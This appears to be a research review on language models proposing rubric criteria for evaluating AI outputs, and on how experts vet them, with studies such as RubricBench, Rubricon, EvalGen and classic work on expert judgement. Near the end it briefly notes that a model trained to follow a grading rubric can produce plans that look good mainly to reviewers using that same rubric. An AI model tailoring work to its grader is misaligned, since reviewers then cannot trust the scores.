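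More computation didn't close the gap. GPT-4o-mini did slightly worse with 32 sampled lists than with four, and extra rounds of revision left Gemini-3-Flash at about 58%. But Gemini-3-Flash reached 75.4% with just two criteria drawn at random from each human list. A few well-chosen criteria seem to have helped more than a long list of the model's own.

These pairs aren't typical, however. *RubricBench* looked for worse answers that seemed polished. It also had judge models write out their reasoning and kept examples where that reasoning contained at least two distinct errors. Choosing pairs partly because models struggle with them tends to make models look worse. A senior reviewer also edited the human lists, and the team spot-checked some of them against further answers. The gap of 22 to 28 points is therefore probably larger than a developer would find on ordinary outputs.

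### When a proposed list reverses the verdict

A missing criterion can change the result, as in the question about saving 120,000 over 30 years, which gave no interest rate. That sum grows to about 291,000 at 3% a year and about 519,000 at 5%, so an answer that guesses the rate can be wrong by more than 200,000.

The human-written list for this question had three criteria: identify the missing information, avoid a specific calculation based on guesses, and ask the user for what is missing. The answer that asked for the rate met all three, and the one that assumed 3% met none. The model's list checked the arithmetic instead, which favored the answer that assumed 3%, so a reviewer who applied that list accurately would choose the wrong answer.

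The human-written list has a weakness too. An answer that asked for the rate and also showed the totals at 3% and 5% might help the user most, but it would arguably fail the criterion against calculating from guesses.

One request was for Java code to convert every database query from SQL, a standard database language, to the form MongoDB uses. One answer claimed to handle everything but contained only a partial converter. The other said that this was unrealistic and offered code for a limited set of queries. The second answer did better on the human list because it was honest about its scope. Under the model's list, which required the code to handle "all the cases", the honest answer failed for being incomplete and the misleading one passed.

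The right verdict here may be less obvious than it looks. *RubricBench* uses this request again as an example of judges misapplying human criteria. In that example, one answer's code doesn't compile, while the other's compiles but has only comments in place of the conversion logic. *RubricBench* says a judge was wrong to choose the answer that compiles. This may be a different pair of answers, but it shows that admitting a limitation isn't enough if the code that follows doesn't work.

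The same failure is more serious when the request is harmful. One user asked for a fetishistic description of a real celebrity's body. The human-written criteria required a refusal, but the model-written criteria checked for vivid physical detail. On the safety pairs, judges using model-written criteria chose correctly only 25% to 39% of the time, worse than guessing, compared with 89% to 95% for judges using human-written criteria.

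In the nutrition study, the dietitians wanted the chatbot to ask questions, but the models never proposed this as a criterion. Here too, the missing criterion conflicts with the request itself.

### Whether a surplus criterion is a bad one

*RubricBench* overstates the evidence by calling the surplus rate a "hallucination rate", which suggests that models invent most of their criteria. A surplus criterion may be valid but missing from the human reference list, which is short and keeps only what the annotators agreed on. In one pair of answers giving hydration advice, both met every human criterion, so if one was better, the reason wasn't on the list.

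The matching rule also inflates the surplus rate. A proposed criterion matches a reference criterion only if both would accept and reject essentially the same answers. If the reference list requires "Gives a daily fluid target" and the model proposes "Discusses hydration", the proposed criterion is too broad to match, so it counts as surplus and the reference criterion counts as missed. One vague criterion on the right topic thus worsens both measures. A model also does the matching. Human annotators agreed with it on 79% of a sample of 200 proposed criteria, which is reasonable but leaves about one label in five open to dispute.

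*RubricBench* tested relevance more directly by having Claude Haiku 4.5 rate how necessary each criterion was to the request, from 1 (irrelevant or invented) to 5 (essential). The lowest rating went to 17.9% of 732 model-written criteria and 10.1% of 574 human-written ones. Claude might be lenient towards criteria that resemble its own, but 17.9% is far below the surplus rates of 54% to 76%, so most surplus criteria are probably relevant to some degree.

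The larger difference was in what the criteria were strict about. Model-written criteria more often demanded exact wording, format or keywords (12.8%, against 7.7% for people), and their strictness ratings were less correlated with their importance ratings (0.13, against 0.31 for people). For example, a model-written criterion might require a particular software library that nobody asked for.

Few of the models' criteria were irrelevant, but even a relevant criterion can't separate two answers that both meet it. This may be why models gained so little from their own lists.

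Researchers can also look for bad criteria without a reference list. Chen and colleagues' RIFT framework sorts the faults of generated rubrics into eight types, including unreliability and failure to measure the right content. Its automatic checks agreed fairly well with experts' labels, with an F1 score (which reflects both missed faults and false alarms) of up to 0.86 out of 1.

### Tasks that depend on specialist knowledge

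In *Learning to judge*, Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi (2026) had models write their own criteria and then score text with them, a method called GER-Eval. The criteria were easy to interpret and suited to the task, and each model applied its own fairly consistently. But the scores became less reliable on factual and knowledge-heavy tasks, where an evaluator would most want a human expert.

The criteria may not have caused this drop. To score "The dietary advice is accurate", a model has to know which advice is accurate, and it may lack that knowledge even when the criterion is good. A dietitian could apply the same criterion using her own knowledge. The result is therefore stronger evidence that models score poorly than that they write poor criteria.

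Siro and colleagues also found that criteria were consistent within a model but varied between models. Agreement was higher for closed models such as GPT-4o than for open ones such as Llama. Chen and colleagues conclude that it is a mistake to generate a rubric once and use it for every model. For a human reviewer, the more immediate problem is that her list may depend on which model wrote it. She could find out how much by comparing lists from two or three models, which would take little effort.

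### Whether newer generators have narrowed the gap

The models in the nutrition study were old by 2026, and prompting has improved since. Dhole and Agichtein still found that a model working from the question alone wrote generic and underspecified criteria, though their model was fairly small. *Rubricon*, from October 2026, better shows what a stronger model can do with a more elaborate method. It used GPT-5.1 to draft and refine criteria for four sets of tasks that already had expert rubrics. It then scored eight new answers to each task with the model's criteria and with the expert rubrics, and compared the two rankings.

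| Tasks | Rank correlation with the expert rubric | Criteria per task, *Rubricon* | Criteria per task, experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance and law (PRBench) | 0.516 | 38.8 | 16.6 |
| Finance, consulting and physics (ProfBench) | 0.424 | 41.9 | 30.5 |
| Health (HealthBench) | 0.388 | 23.4 | 14.7 |
| Shopping, DIY, gaming and food (ACE) | 0.385 | 25.0 | 7.4 |

On all four sets, *Rubricon* beat every other automatic method it tested. Its average correlation of 0.428 was 9% higher than the next best method's, but still modest. When two rankings of eight answers correlate at 0.43, an answer's position differs between them by about 2.4 places (root mean square), compared with 3.2 for random rankings.

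Part of the remaining disagreement may come from the grader rather than the criteria. A smaller model, GPT-5 mini, applied both lists, and its agreement with experts on individual checks was only 0.58 after correcting for chance, where 1 is perfect. Such noise lowers the correlation even between two equally good lists. Two experts who wrote separate rubrics for the same task might also produce different rankings, so the correlation between their rankings would be a fairer target than 1.

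The expert rubrics also have faults. *Rubricon* left out the chemistry tasks in ProfBench because the expert criteria were sometimes vague and required inconsistent levels of numerical precision. A generated list that differs from rubrics like these may sometimes be better.

Experts also contributed to some of the generated lists. For finance and law, where the correlation was highest, GPT-5.1 received an expert's step-by-step reasoning for each task, and for health it received an expert-written answer. When a different generator received this material together with sample answers, it improved from 0.226 to 0.353 on finance and law and from 0.172 to 0.279 on health. The results for these tasks therefore don't show what GPT-5.1 could propose without an expert's help.

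On the *RubricBench* pairs, where the generator had no expert material, the gap remained wide. Scoring with *Rubricon*'s criteria favored the preferred answer 59.8% of the time, even though this figure counts only the comparisons in which the two answers' scores clearly differed, about half of them. GPT-5.1 with human criteria had chosen correctly on 82.9% of all pairs. The two experiments used different judges and scoring rules, so the exact difference means little, but the results don't suggest that the gap has closed. Newer models than GPT-5.1 were available by October 2026 and might do better.

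The strongest evidence of progress comes from training. *Rubricon* trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to satisfy generated criteria on 1,204 health questions, then scored it with physicians' criteria on 500 others. Its score rose by 20.5%, from about 0.61 to 0.74. This is hard to reconcile with the experiment in *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*, where edits that raised an answer's score on one rubric barely raised it on another. The expert-written answers given to the generator may explain some of the difference, and training may also improve answers in ways that editing finished text does not. In any case, the generated criteria must have captured a fair amount of what the physicians wanted.

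None of these results measures coverage. Two lists can rank eight answers alike while checking for different things, particularly if the better answers are better in most respects. To find out whether a proposed list includes every important safety check, a clinic would still have to compare the criteria directly.

A longer list also takes more work to apply. *Rubricon* produced 25 criteria for each consumer task, while experts wrote about seven. A reviewer checking 40 answers would have to make 1,000 judgements with the longer list, instead of about 300.

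## How experts check and revise the proposed criteria

A dietitian who receives 25 proposed criteria can accept, reword, split, merge or delete them, change their weights, and add her own. *CoPrompter* (2024) describes a tool built around this kind of editing. A model turns the guidelines in a prompt into questions about the output, each with an expected answer and a tag that marks it as main task, subtask or format. The user can change the questions, answers and tags, add questions, and delete those that seem unimportant or repeat another.

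In the research on this stage, the people who edited the proposed criteria were mostly software developers and students, and a model usually applied the finished list. The research is therefore better evidence of how people revise criteria than of what specialists gain by revising them.

### What to check

Each criterion should be relevant to the task, test only one thing, be possible to judge from the output, and separate good answers from bad ones. These invented examples for the Crohn's question each fail one of those requirements.

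| Test | Draft criterion that fails it | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant | Opens with a friendly greeting | Delete it |
| Single | Explains how to reintroduce fibre and when to see a doctor | Split it in two |
| Decidable from the output | Leads to fewer flare-ups | Replace it with the advice that should have this effect |
| Separates good from bad | Gives advice about food | Make it more specific |

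A criterion that every available answer passes can still be worth keeping as a safety check, so for the last test it is better to check whether a plausible bad answer would fail it.

The list as a whole should be complete, free of duplicates and sensibly weighted. Weights need care because minor strengths can make up for a serious fault in a weighted average. If an answer loses 30 points out of 100 for recommending an unsafe food but meets every other criterion, it still scores 70. A dietitian might prefer to fail any answer with that fault, whatever its other scores.

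Completeness is the hardest of these to check, because the reviewer has to think of something that isn't in front of her.

### Starting without suggestions

An expert might not solve this by writing the whole list herself. Pan and colleagues interviewed practitioners who were experts in evaluating language models, not in journalism. Each used EvaluLLM to find the best model for writing news headlines. They got no suggestions and had to write the model judge's criteria in their own words, starting from an empty text box.

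One participant struggled because he had to define his criteria before he could see any headlines. Participants tended to start with objective qualities such as accuracy and consider style later. Many wanted editable templates and expected to need several rounds of revision. Some also typed a step-by-step evaluation procedure into the box meant only for criteria. Pan and colleagues recommend refining criteria on a small, representative sample of outputs before applying them to the full set.

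In EvalLM, which Kim and colleagues introduced in 2023, users also define the criteria first, and a model then rates outputs on them. Pan and colleagues cite EvalLM as evidence that people often develop new criteria while they evaluate. If so, reviewers need to see outputs while they are still revising the criteria.

### How EvalGen works

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, presented EvalGen, a tool that combines suggested criteria with human grading. It works in six steps:

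1. GPT-4 reads the prompt that produced the outputs and suggests pass-or-fail criteria. The user can instead write criteria by hand, or grade at least five outputs before seeing any suggestions.
2. The user edits, deletes and adds criteria, and chooses whether a computer program or a model will check each one.
3. GPT-4 writes candidate checks for each criterion, in the form of short programs or prompts for a model judge.
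4. While the candidates run, the user grades outputs as good or bad and can explain the bad grades.
5. For each criterion, EvalGen keeps the candidate that best matches the user's grades.
6. A report card shows how well the chosen checks match those grades, and the user can then run them on all the outputs.

The match depends on how many bad outputs the checks catch and how many good ones they wrongly reject:

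catch rate = bad outputs that fail at least one check / all bad outputs

false-alarm rate = good outputs that fail at least one check / all good outputs

alignment = 2 × catch rate × (1 − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate + 1 − false-alarm rate)

The catch rate, which Shankar and colleagues call "coverage", is calculated over outputs, unlike the coverage of a proposed list, which is calculated over criteria. Users grade each answer as a whole, and EvalGen uses the grades to choose how to check a criterion, not which criteria to use. If a user marks an answer as bad for a reason that no criterion mentions, EvalGen doesn't add the missing criterion, and the answer may pass every check and lower the catch rate.

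Shankar and colleagues first compared EvalGen with SPADE, an earlier system that writes criteria and checks without asking the user about them. One task was to extract information from 84 transcripts of calls between doctors and patients without revealing personal details. EvalGen did as well as SPADE with three checks instead of five, and one of SPADE's checks, for neutral tone, was unnecessary. Both systems missed 18 of the 27 bad outputs, but this figure doesn't show whether a criterion was missing or a check worked badly.

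The other task was to write descriptions of 100 Amazon products. EvalGen caught 73% of the bad descriptions with four checks, while SPADE caught 49% with nine. Both wrongly rejected 39% of the good ones. EvalGen used only 16 of the graded outputs for each task, whereas SPADE used all of them.

These results suggest that a person can shorten a proposed list without making it worse. But in this test the researchers chose EvalGen's criteria themselves. Two of them had graded all the outputs, so they may have known the common faults better than an ordinary user. The two systems also select checks differently, which could explain part of the gain.

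### How people used it

Nine people who build products with language models took part in the user study. A model had extracted up to three well-known people or other entities from each of 100 tweets and described each entity in a sentence. Participants had up to 40 minutes to build checks for these outputs while thinking aloud, and then answered questions for about 10 minutes.

Six of the nine participants started with GPT-4's suggestions, one wrote a criterion before getting suggestions, and two graded some outputs first. They typically removed some of the proposed criteria and added one or two. Eight were pleasantly surprised by the suggestions, and one said they helped with "writer's block".

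Participants were less satisfied with the finished checks than with the suggested criteria. When asked whether the checks matched their grades, they gave a median rating of 4 on a seven-point scale, with ratings ranging from 1 to 6. Their satisfaction with the suggestions is weak evidence that the list was good, because most had no list of their own to compare it with. They could more easily see that the proposed criteria were sensible than notice what was missing.

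People who accepted the same criterion also didn't always agree on its meaning. Everyone had a criterion against hashtags in the output. One participant meant that if a tweet contained "#Nike", the model shouldn't extract Nike at all. Another was happy with "Nike" as long as the model dropped the hash sign. Both got a program that searched for the hash sign, which suited only the second person. More grading couldn't fix this, because every candidate check was based on the same misreading. Reviewers who share a list of criteria would do better to settle such differences before they start scoring.

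Several participants doubted their own grades on criteria such as word count, which a program can check more reliably than a person. Experts' time is better spent on criteria that need their judgement, so checking a list includes deciding which items they should score.

### Criteria drift

Shankar and colleagues introduced the term "criteria drift" after seeing their participants' standards change during grading. People need criteria to grade outputs, but they also work out what their criteria are by grading.

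Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. For instance, two of them at first rejected any output that included an entity that wasn't a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns. Another participant, unsure what to do about hashtags, said "it's hard to know until you see it".

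Not all of these changes are improvements. A reviewer who adds a criterion for a real fault has learned something, but loosening a requirement from "all" to "most" could be either a sensible correction or a lower standard. Suppose a dietitian requires a fluid target, finds that none of the first ten answers gives one, and makes the criterion optional. She may have realised that the target doesn't matter much, or she may have got used to poor answers. It would help to ask whether she would have made the same change if half the answers had included a target.

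In a study by Shankar and colleagues, five of nine people changed their criteria in under an hour, mostly on one unfamiliar task. Shankar and colleagues conclude that nobody can completely determine the criteria before judging outputs. They also doubt that more time would have settled their participants' criteria, and compare evaluation to the law, where new cases keep raising new questions. Their study doesn't establish this, and a dietitian who has reviewed hundreds of similar answers might have fairly stable criteria, at least until a new chatbot makes new kinds of mistakes.

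Even if the strong claim is wrong, a list of criteria that someone fixes before seeing any outputs will probably be incomplete, whether a model or an expert wrote it. When the list changes partway through a review, some earlier verdicts no longer follow the same standard as later ones.

### Which verdicts need regrading

Suppose the dietitian has scored 15 of 40 answers when she adds a criterion about fluids. She has to go back to all 15, but only to check for fluids. If she relaxes an existing criterion, she only has to recheck the answers that failed it, and if she tightens one, only the answers that passed it. If she deletes a criterion or changes a weight, she only has to recalculate the scores. If she had given each answer a single overall judgement, she would have to reread all 15 after any change in her standards, because she couldn't tell which judgements depended on the standard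 that changed.

Reviewers who don't go back to their earlier grades may keep applying an old standard to stay consistent. One participant in the EvalGen study twice gave an output a bad grade they didn't think it deserved, to match earlier grades. EvalGen also made criteria awkward to revise, because users who wanted to add one during grading had to wait for all the checks to finish and then start the process again.

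Experts' standards can also shift between reviews. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) describes a way to correct for this. Participants rated control ideas in two waves, and the researchers subtracted each person's change in those ratings from their later ratings of AI-generated ideas. A dietitian could do something similar by rescoring a few old answers at each review. If she now scores them five points lower than she did last month, a new chatbot that scores five points below the old one may be no worse.

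In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people who assessed a chatbot over two rounds became more familiar with the criteria but not necessarily more accurate, and they often confused one criterion with another. This is a reason to clarify the definitions between rounds instead of relying on repetition to improve the verdicts.

### What later tools changed

EvalLM, EvaluLLM and EvalGen are now mostly of historical interest as software, and newer models have replaced the ones they used. Later tools have made it easier to move between the criteria and the outputs. With *EvalAssist* (2025), a user can test a criterion on a few examples, revise it, then apply it to a larger dataset. EvalAssist also has a catalogue of predefined criteria, similar to the templates EvaluLLM's users wanted.

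*Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) goes further with a tool, Attune, that derives the criteria from outputs. The criteria come from what outputs with the same score have in common and what separates them from outputs with other scores. These rules must account for every output, including the unusual ones. This avoids writing criteria in advance, but an omission shared by all the outputs would still be hard to find by comparing them.

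*iRULER* (Bai, Muller and colleagues, 2026) adds feedback on the rubric itself. The user describes a writing task, and GPT-4.1 can recommend criteria and draft descriptions of each level of performance. The same model then scores the rubric against a "rubric-of-rubrics", which covers how well the criteria fit the task, how distinct the levels are, and how descriptive the language is. The user can ask why the rubric got its score and not a higher one, or request an improved version and adopt it with one click. She can also edit the rubric after using it on a piece of writing.

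To test this, 36 people, nearly all of them students, each wrote two rubrics from scratch, one for social media advertisements and one for student speeches. A third used iRULER, another third saw scores on the rubric-of-rubrics without explanations, and the rest saw only an overall score and a general comment. The last two groups could also ask a chatbot to suggest revisions.

| Feedback on the rubric | Average final score on the rubric-of-rubrics (out of 100) |
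|---|---|
| iRULER | 86.3 |
| Scores without explanations | 79.7 |
| Overall score and general comment | 78.4 |

iRULER didn't significantly change how long people took or how many revisions they made. The main problem with this result is that a model awarded the final scores, using the same standard that had guided the iRULER group's revisions. Users could even adopt a version that the model had written to score higher. The iRULER rubrics also did better when a model scored them without the rubric-of-rubrics (83.1, against 77.4 and 76.8), which helps a little. But the human experts in the study checked only the model's scores for essays, not its scores for rubrics. So iRULER helped people write rubrics that a model rated more highly, and nobody tested whether the rubrics led to better verdicts.

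The rubric-of-rubrics addresses completeness. One participant said that it evaluated whether their three criteria covered every aspect of the advertisement. However, the same model both recommends criteria and checks for gaps. If it doesn't propose that a dietary chatbot ask follow-up questions, it may also miss the absence of that criterion from the rubric.

In a smaller study, six people wrote, used and revised rubrics, averaging 1.9 rounds of revision. One noticed that the criterion for organisation also measured grammar, and narrowed it to structure. Such faults are much easier to see when using a rubric than when reading it. Another participant valued being able to test the rubric immediately, but said that judging the rubric and the essay together "felt like my brain was splitting in two". This strain is a reason to separate the two tasks, perhaps by revising the criteria on five answers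 and then scoring the rest.

### What an approval rate measures

Some researchers report how many of a model's proposed criteria people approve. In *MERIT*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used a model to list the expertise needed to review a given scientific paper. Five master's and doctoral students in computer science then checked 405 of these items, from 100 papers. They judged whether each "core" item was essential for evaluating the paper's main contribution, and whether each "secondary" item was relevant supporting expertise. A majority approved 363 items (89.6%). The rate was slightly higher for core items (91.0%) than for secondary ones (88.4%).

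This is only indirect evidence about criteria for AI outputs, because these criteria describe reviewers. The students had research experience, but a senior researcher might have been stricter about what counts as essential. An item needed only three of five votes, so the figure doesn't show how often the students all agreed.

With an acceptance rate of 89.6% and about four items per paper, about 36% of the lists would contain at least one rejected item if the rejected items were spread at random (1 − 0.896⁴ ≈ 0.36). Someone who relied on these lists without checking them would often use a criterion that most of the students rejected.

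A more basic limit is that Yang and colleagues didn't ask the students what was missing. The approval rate is the number of approved criteria divided by the number proposed, so a criterion that the model never proposed can't affect it. Suppose that ten points matter in an answer to the Crohn's question, and two models each propose ten criteria:

| | List A | List B |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria that the dietitian approves | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
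| Approval rate | 90% | 70% |
| Important points that the approved criteria cover | 4 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Coverage | 40% | 70% |

List A has the higher approval rate because its criteria give the dietitian little reason to reject them. Several test the same point in different words. List B contains more mistakes, but it is the more useful list once she deletes them. Deleting the rejected criteria brings both lists to 100% approval without changing their coverage. Adding ten more harmless restatements to List A would raise its approval rate to 95%, also without changing its coverage.

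An answer that gets the four points on List A right and the other six wrong scores 100 on that list, but would score 40 if all ten points counted equally. *RubricBench* measured low coverage, which suggests such gaps are common.

An omission can also affect the outputs themselves if the model that writes them receives the list. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) uses a prompt instructing a model to address every aspect of the grading rubric in its research plan. The prompt also includes general instructions, such as to account for confounders, which may make up for some gaps in the rubric. But a plan that follows the rubric closely will look good to anyone who reviews it with the same rubric.

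Asking the approvers what each list lacks would help catch the omissions they notice. Estimating how many they miss requires comparing the lists with ones that people wrote independently.

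## Whether explicit criteria capture experts' tacit judgement

Comparing a model's list of criteria with lists that experts wrote on their own only works if experts can write down what they look for. If much of their judgement is tacit, their own lists will have gaps too, and a proposed list might help fill them. Most of the evidence comes from psychology and research on grading, and it concerns scoring by separate features in general. Only a small part of it involves criteria that a language model proposed.

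### Knowing more than one can say

The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". People can pick a familiar face out of a crowd, for example, but usually can't say how they recognise it. Similarly, a dietitian who has read hundreds of diet plans may see at once that a plan wouldn't work for someone in a flare-up, and look for the reason afterwards.

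The reason an expert finds for her judgement may not be the real one. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right. None gave position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people have "little or no introspective access to higher order cognitive processes" (quoted in the Wikipedia article *Introspection illusion*).

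Wilson accepted in 2002 that these claims had gone too far, according to the same article. Dewey's *Balancing the evidential scales for the mental unconscious* reviews a 2023 book in which Ben Newell and David Shanks argue that much of the evidence for unconscious influences on judgement fails to replicate. The stockings are also an unusual case, because the shoppers had no real difference to notice, whereas a dietitian who rejects an answer for recommending raw vegetables can point to the sentence containing that advice.

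Even a weaker version of the claim is a problem for rubrics. If a dietitian sincerely says that she marked an answer down for its tone, a criterion about tone may not reproduce her verdicts, so someone would have to check whether it does.

### Drawing the standards out

Experts may find it easier to compare outputs than to explain a verdict on one of them. In 1955, the psychologist George Kelly introduced the repertory grid, which uses comparisons to study how people understand the others in their lives. An interviewer picks three items and asks how two of them are alike and unlike the third. Given three answers to the Crohn's question, a dietitian might reply that two of them change the advice when symptoms flare up and the third gives one fixed diet. Her reply supplies a scale from "changes with symptoms" to "fixed", on which she rates all the answers. The interviewer then repeats the question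 with other sets of three until the dietitian can name no new differences.

The finished grid shows how every answer rates on every scale. If two scales produce nearly the same ratings, they may be two names for one standard. But like other methods that compare outputs, the grid can't reveal what every answer leaves out, unless the interviewer adds an answer written by a dietitian.

Judgement analysis infers an expert's criteria from her ratings, without asking her to explain them. She gives each output an overall rating, someone records the output's features, and a regression finds the weights on those features that best reproduce her ratings. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) traces the idea to 1923, when Henry Wallace suggested using it to find out what was on a corn judge's mind. If a dietitian's ratings drop by 20 points whenever an answer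 gives no advice for flare-ups, and hardly change with its length, that advice probably matters more to her than length does, whatever reasons she gives.

Dawes says regression needs 15 or 20 cases per feature before its fitted weights do better on new cases than equal weights. A rubric with ten criteria would need 150 to 200 rated answers, and a clinic with 40 rated answers could fit weights for about two criteria. Regression also can't identify a feature that nobody recorded.

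A list of proposed criteria can draw an expert's attention to something that the outputs lack and that the expert hasn't thought to mention. Polanyi described a similar aid to memory, in which police showed a witness a large collection of pictures of noses, mouths and other features, and the witness picked the ones that matched the face they had seen. A witness who couldn't describe the face could still help build a fair likeness of it. But they couldn't explain how they matched the pictures to their memory, so the method conveyed only part of what they knew. Any feature missing from the collection, such as a scar, would also be missing from the likeness.

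Rejecting a wrong criterion may be as useful as accepting a right one. In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o for criteria for judging pictures of a guide cane, which helps a blind person detect obstacles. One criterion required a red band near the bottom. The researchers had learned from blind and low-vision people that red tape often signals that the user is also deaf, so a picture of an ordinary guide cane doesn't need it. Few people would think to write "needs no red band" unprompted. Pictures of canes prompted the discussion before anyone looked at GPT-4o's list, but a mistaken criterion could do the same.

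These examples make it plausible that recognising a standard is easier than stating one. They don't show how much of an expert's judgement the resulting criteria capture.

### The lens model

Psychologists have an equation for this, called the lens model. Kenneth Hammond and colleagues published the first version in 1964, and Ledyard Tucker soon rewrote it in the form below. To use it, a researcher needs each output's measured features, the expert's overall rating of it, and a separate measure of its true quality. For dietary advice, that measure might be the consensus of a large panel or, ideally, how patients fared.

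The researcher runs two regressions on the same features. One predicts true quality, and the other predicts the expert's ratings. Then

r = G·Rₑ·Rₛ + C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²)

where every term except the square roots is a correlation:

- r is the expert's accuracy, the correlation between her ratings and true quality.
- Rₑ is how well a weighted sum of the features predicts true quality (the e stands for "environment").
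- Rₛ is how well a weighted sum of the features predicts her ratings (the s stands for "subject", the person judging).
- G is the correlation between the two sets of predictions. It is high if she gives the features roughly the weights they deserve.
- C is the correlation between the errors of the two regressions. It is positive if she tends to rate an output higher than her own weighted sum predicts when the output really is better than its features suggest.

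The first half of the equation covers accuracy that comes through the features, and the second half covers the rest. The expert might notice something nobody measured, or combine the features in a way a sum can't. For instance, she might object to raw vegetables only when the answer doesn't say to avoid them during a flare-up.

If the second regression replaces the expert, its predictions become the verdicts. A weighted sum predicts these perfectly, so Rₛ becomes 1, the second term of the equation becomes 0, and accuracy is G × Rₑ. The replacement leaves out whatever she knew beyond the features, but it also removes her inconsistency, because it always gives the same output the same score.

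If G = 0.9, Rₑ = 0.8 and Rₛ = 0.85, the first half of the equation is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.85 = 0.612. The two square roots are 0.6 and about 0.527, so the second half is about 0.316 × C.

| C | Accuracy of the expert | Accuracy of a linear model of the expert |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| 0.3 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.72 |

A weighted sum is as accurate as the expert's overall judgement when C is about 0.34. It is more accurate when C is lower and less accurate when C is higher. Using explicit criteria may therefore lose very little accuracy or quite a lot, depending on how much valid knowledge the criteria leave out.

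A rubric that takes a weighted average of scores is also a linear model, but an expert who scores each criterion still uses some tacit judgement. She can use a lot of it on a criterion such as "The advice is realistic for someone in the middle of a flare-up", but almost none if the rubric contains only items that anyone could tick, such as whether the answer contains a number of ounces.

### Experts against models of themselves

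*Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) tested whether a model of a psychologist's judgement could replace the psychologist on a real diagnostic problem. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists read the scores of 861 psychiatric patients on an 11-scale personality questionnaire and rated how likely each patient was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. Hospitals and clinics had already diagnosed the patients. Goldberg fitted a regression to each psychologist's ratings, without using the diagnoses, and then checked both the ratings and the regression's predictions against the diagnoses.

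The average psychologist's ratings correlated 0.28 with the diagnoses, and the average model's predictions correlated 0.31. In 25 of 29 cases, the model was more accurate than the psychologist it modelled. When Goldberg built each model from a tenth of the patients and tested it on the rest, the models were still more accurate in 72% of the comparisons.

Goldberg's averages for the terms of the equation show why: G = 0.68, Rₑ = 0.46, Rₛ = 0.77 and C = 0.08. The psychologists had a little valid knowledge that the weighted sums missed, but too little to make up for their inconsistency. This surprised many psychologists, who believed that the diagnosis lay in patterns among the scales and that adding up single scores would miss it. As Ganzach notes, people often argue that experts, more than novices, let the weight of one feature depend on the others.

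But the improvement was small, and it disappeared when Goldberg pooled the psychologists' ratings. The average of all 29 ratings correlated 0.35 with the diagnoses, while a model of that average correlated 0.33. Averaging had already removed most of the inconsistency, so the model could remove little more, and it still left out some valid knowledge. Averaging the overall judgements of several dietitians might therefore work better than having one dietitian use a rubric, but every dietitian would have to read every answer.

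Dawes then asked whether the models worked because they had captured the experts' priorities. He compared how well their predictions correlated with the true outcome against two alternatives: models that weighted every feature equally, and models that used random weights with only the direction of each feature's effect fixed in advance.

| What the judges predicted | Average judge | Average model of a judge | Random weights | Equal weights |
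|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's data) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| First-year grades, 80 judges in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| First-year grades, 41 judges in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Faculty ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Values of ellipses in a laboratory task | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

Random weights did about as well as the experts' own weights, and equal weights did better in every comparison. In the laboratory task, the researchers set each ellipse's value by multiplying its features in pairs and adding the products, yet an equally weighted sum of the features correlated 0.97 with that value. So a model that outperforms its expert may not have captured anything distinctive about her judgement, because almost any weights work well if the features are relevant and each counts in the right direction.

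One apparent exception is a study by Robert Libby, in which 43 bank loan officers classified firms as solvent or heading for bankruptcy slightly more accurately than models of their judgement did (74% against 72%). Goldberg later rescaled some skewed financial ratios, and most of the models were then more accurate than the officers they modelled. So whether the officers or the models did better depended on how the researcher had scaled the ratios.

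Dawes concludes that experts are good at choosing what to look at and at judging each feature, but bad at combining those judgements. He cites a study by Hillel Einhorn in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease. The doctors' overall severity ratings barely predicted how long the patients lived, but a regression on the separate features they had recorded did predict survival. This is good evidence that separate scores can preserve information that an overall judgement loses. But the regression's weights came from the patients' survival times, and a clinic reviewing a chatbot rarely has comparable data on outcomes.

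If Dawes is right, the dietitian should score the criteria and leave the adding to a formula. He would also have her decide what to look for, but a model that proposes the criteria largely takes over that job. The experiments he reviews provide little evidence of how well a model would choose criteria, because in most of them researchers had already chosen relevant features. They also don't test the effect of a missing criterion. Goldberg's psychologists saw only the 11 scores used in the regression, so they couldn't have noticed anything outside it, whereas a dietitian reads the whole answer.

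Dawes describes a case in which policymakers named the criteria and experts applied them. In 1974 the Denver police wanted a new type of bullet, and opponents objected that it caused worse injuries. Hammond and Leonard Adelman asked the policymakers what mattered, and they named three dimensions: stopping the person shot from firing back, the risk of serious injury, and the risk to bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated bullets on each dimension. Weighting the dimensions equally led to a bullet that stopped people more effectively than the existing one and was less likely to injure them seriously, and the city council accepted it. All but eight of the bullets were clearly worse than some other bullet, so the weights mattered only for choosing among those eight.

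The arrangement worked partly because the policymakers had the authority to decide what a police bullet should do. A language model has no such authority over dietary advice, so someone with that authority would have to approve the model's criteria.

### When explaining makes judgement worse

Putting a judgement into words may also change it. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, compared 49 students' preferences among strawberry jams with experts' ratings. According to The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, the students tasted five jams, and half of them wrote down why they liked or disliked each one before rating it. The others explained an unrelated choice. The students who gave reasons for their jam preferences agreed less with the experts than the others did.

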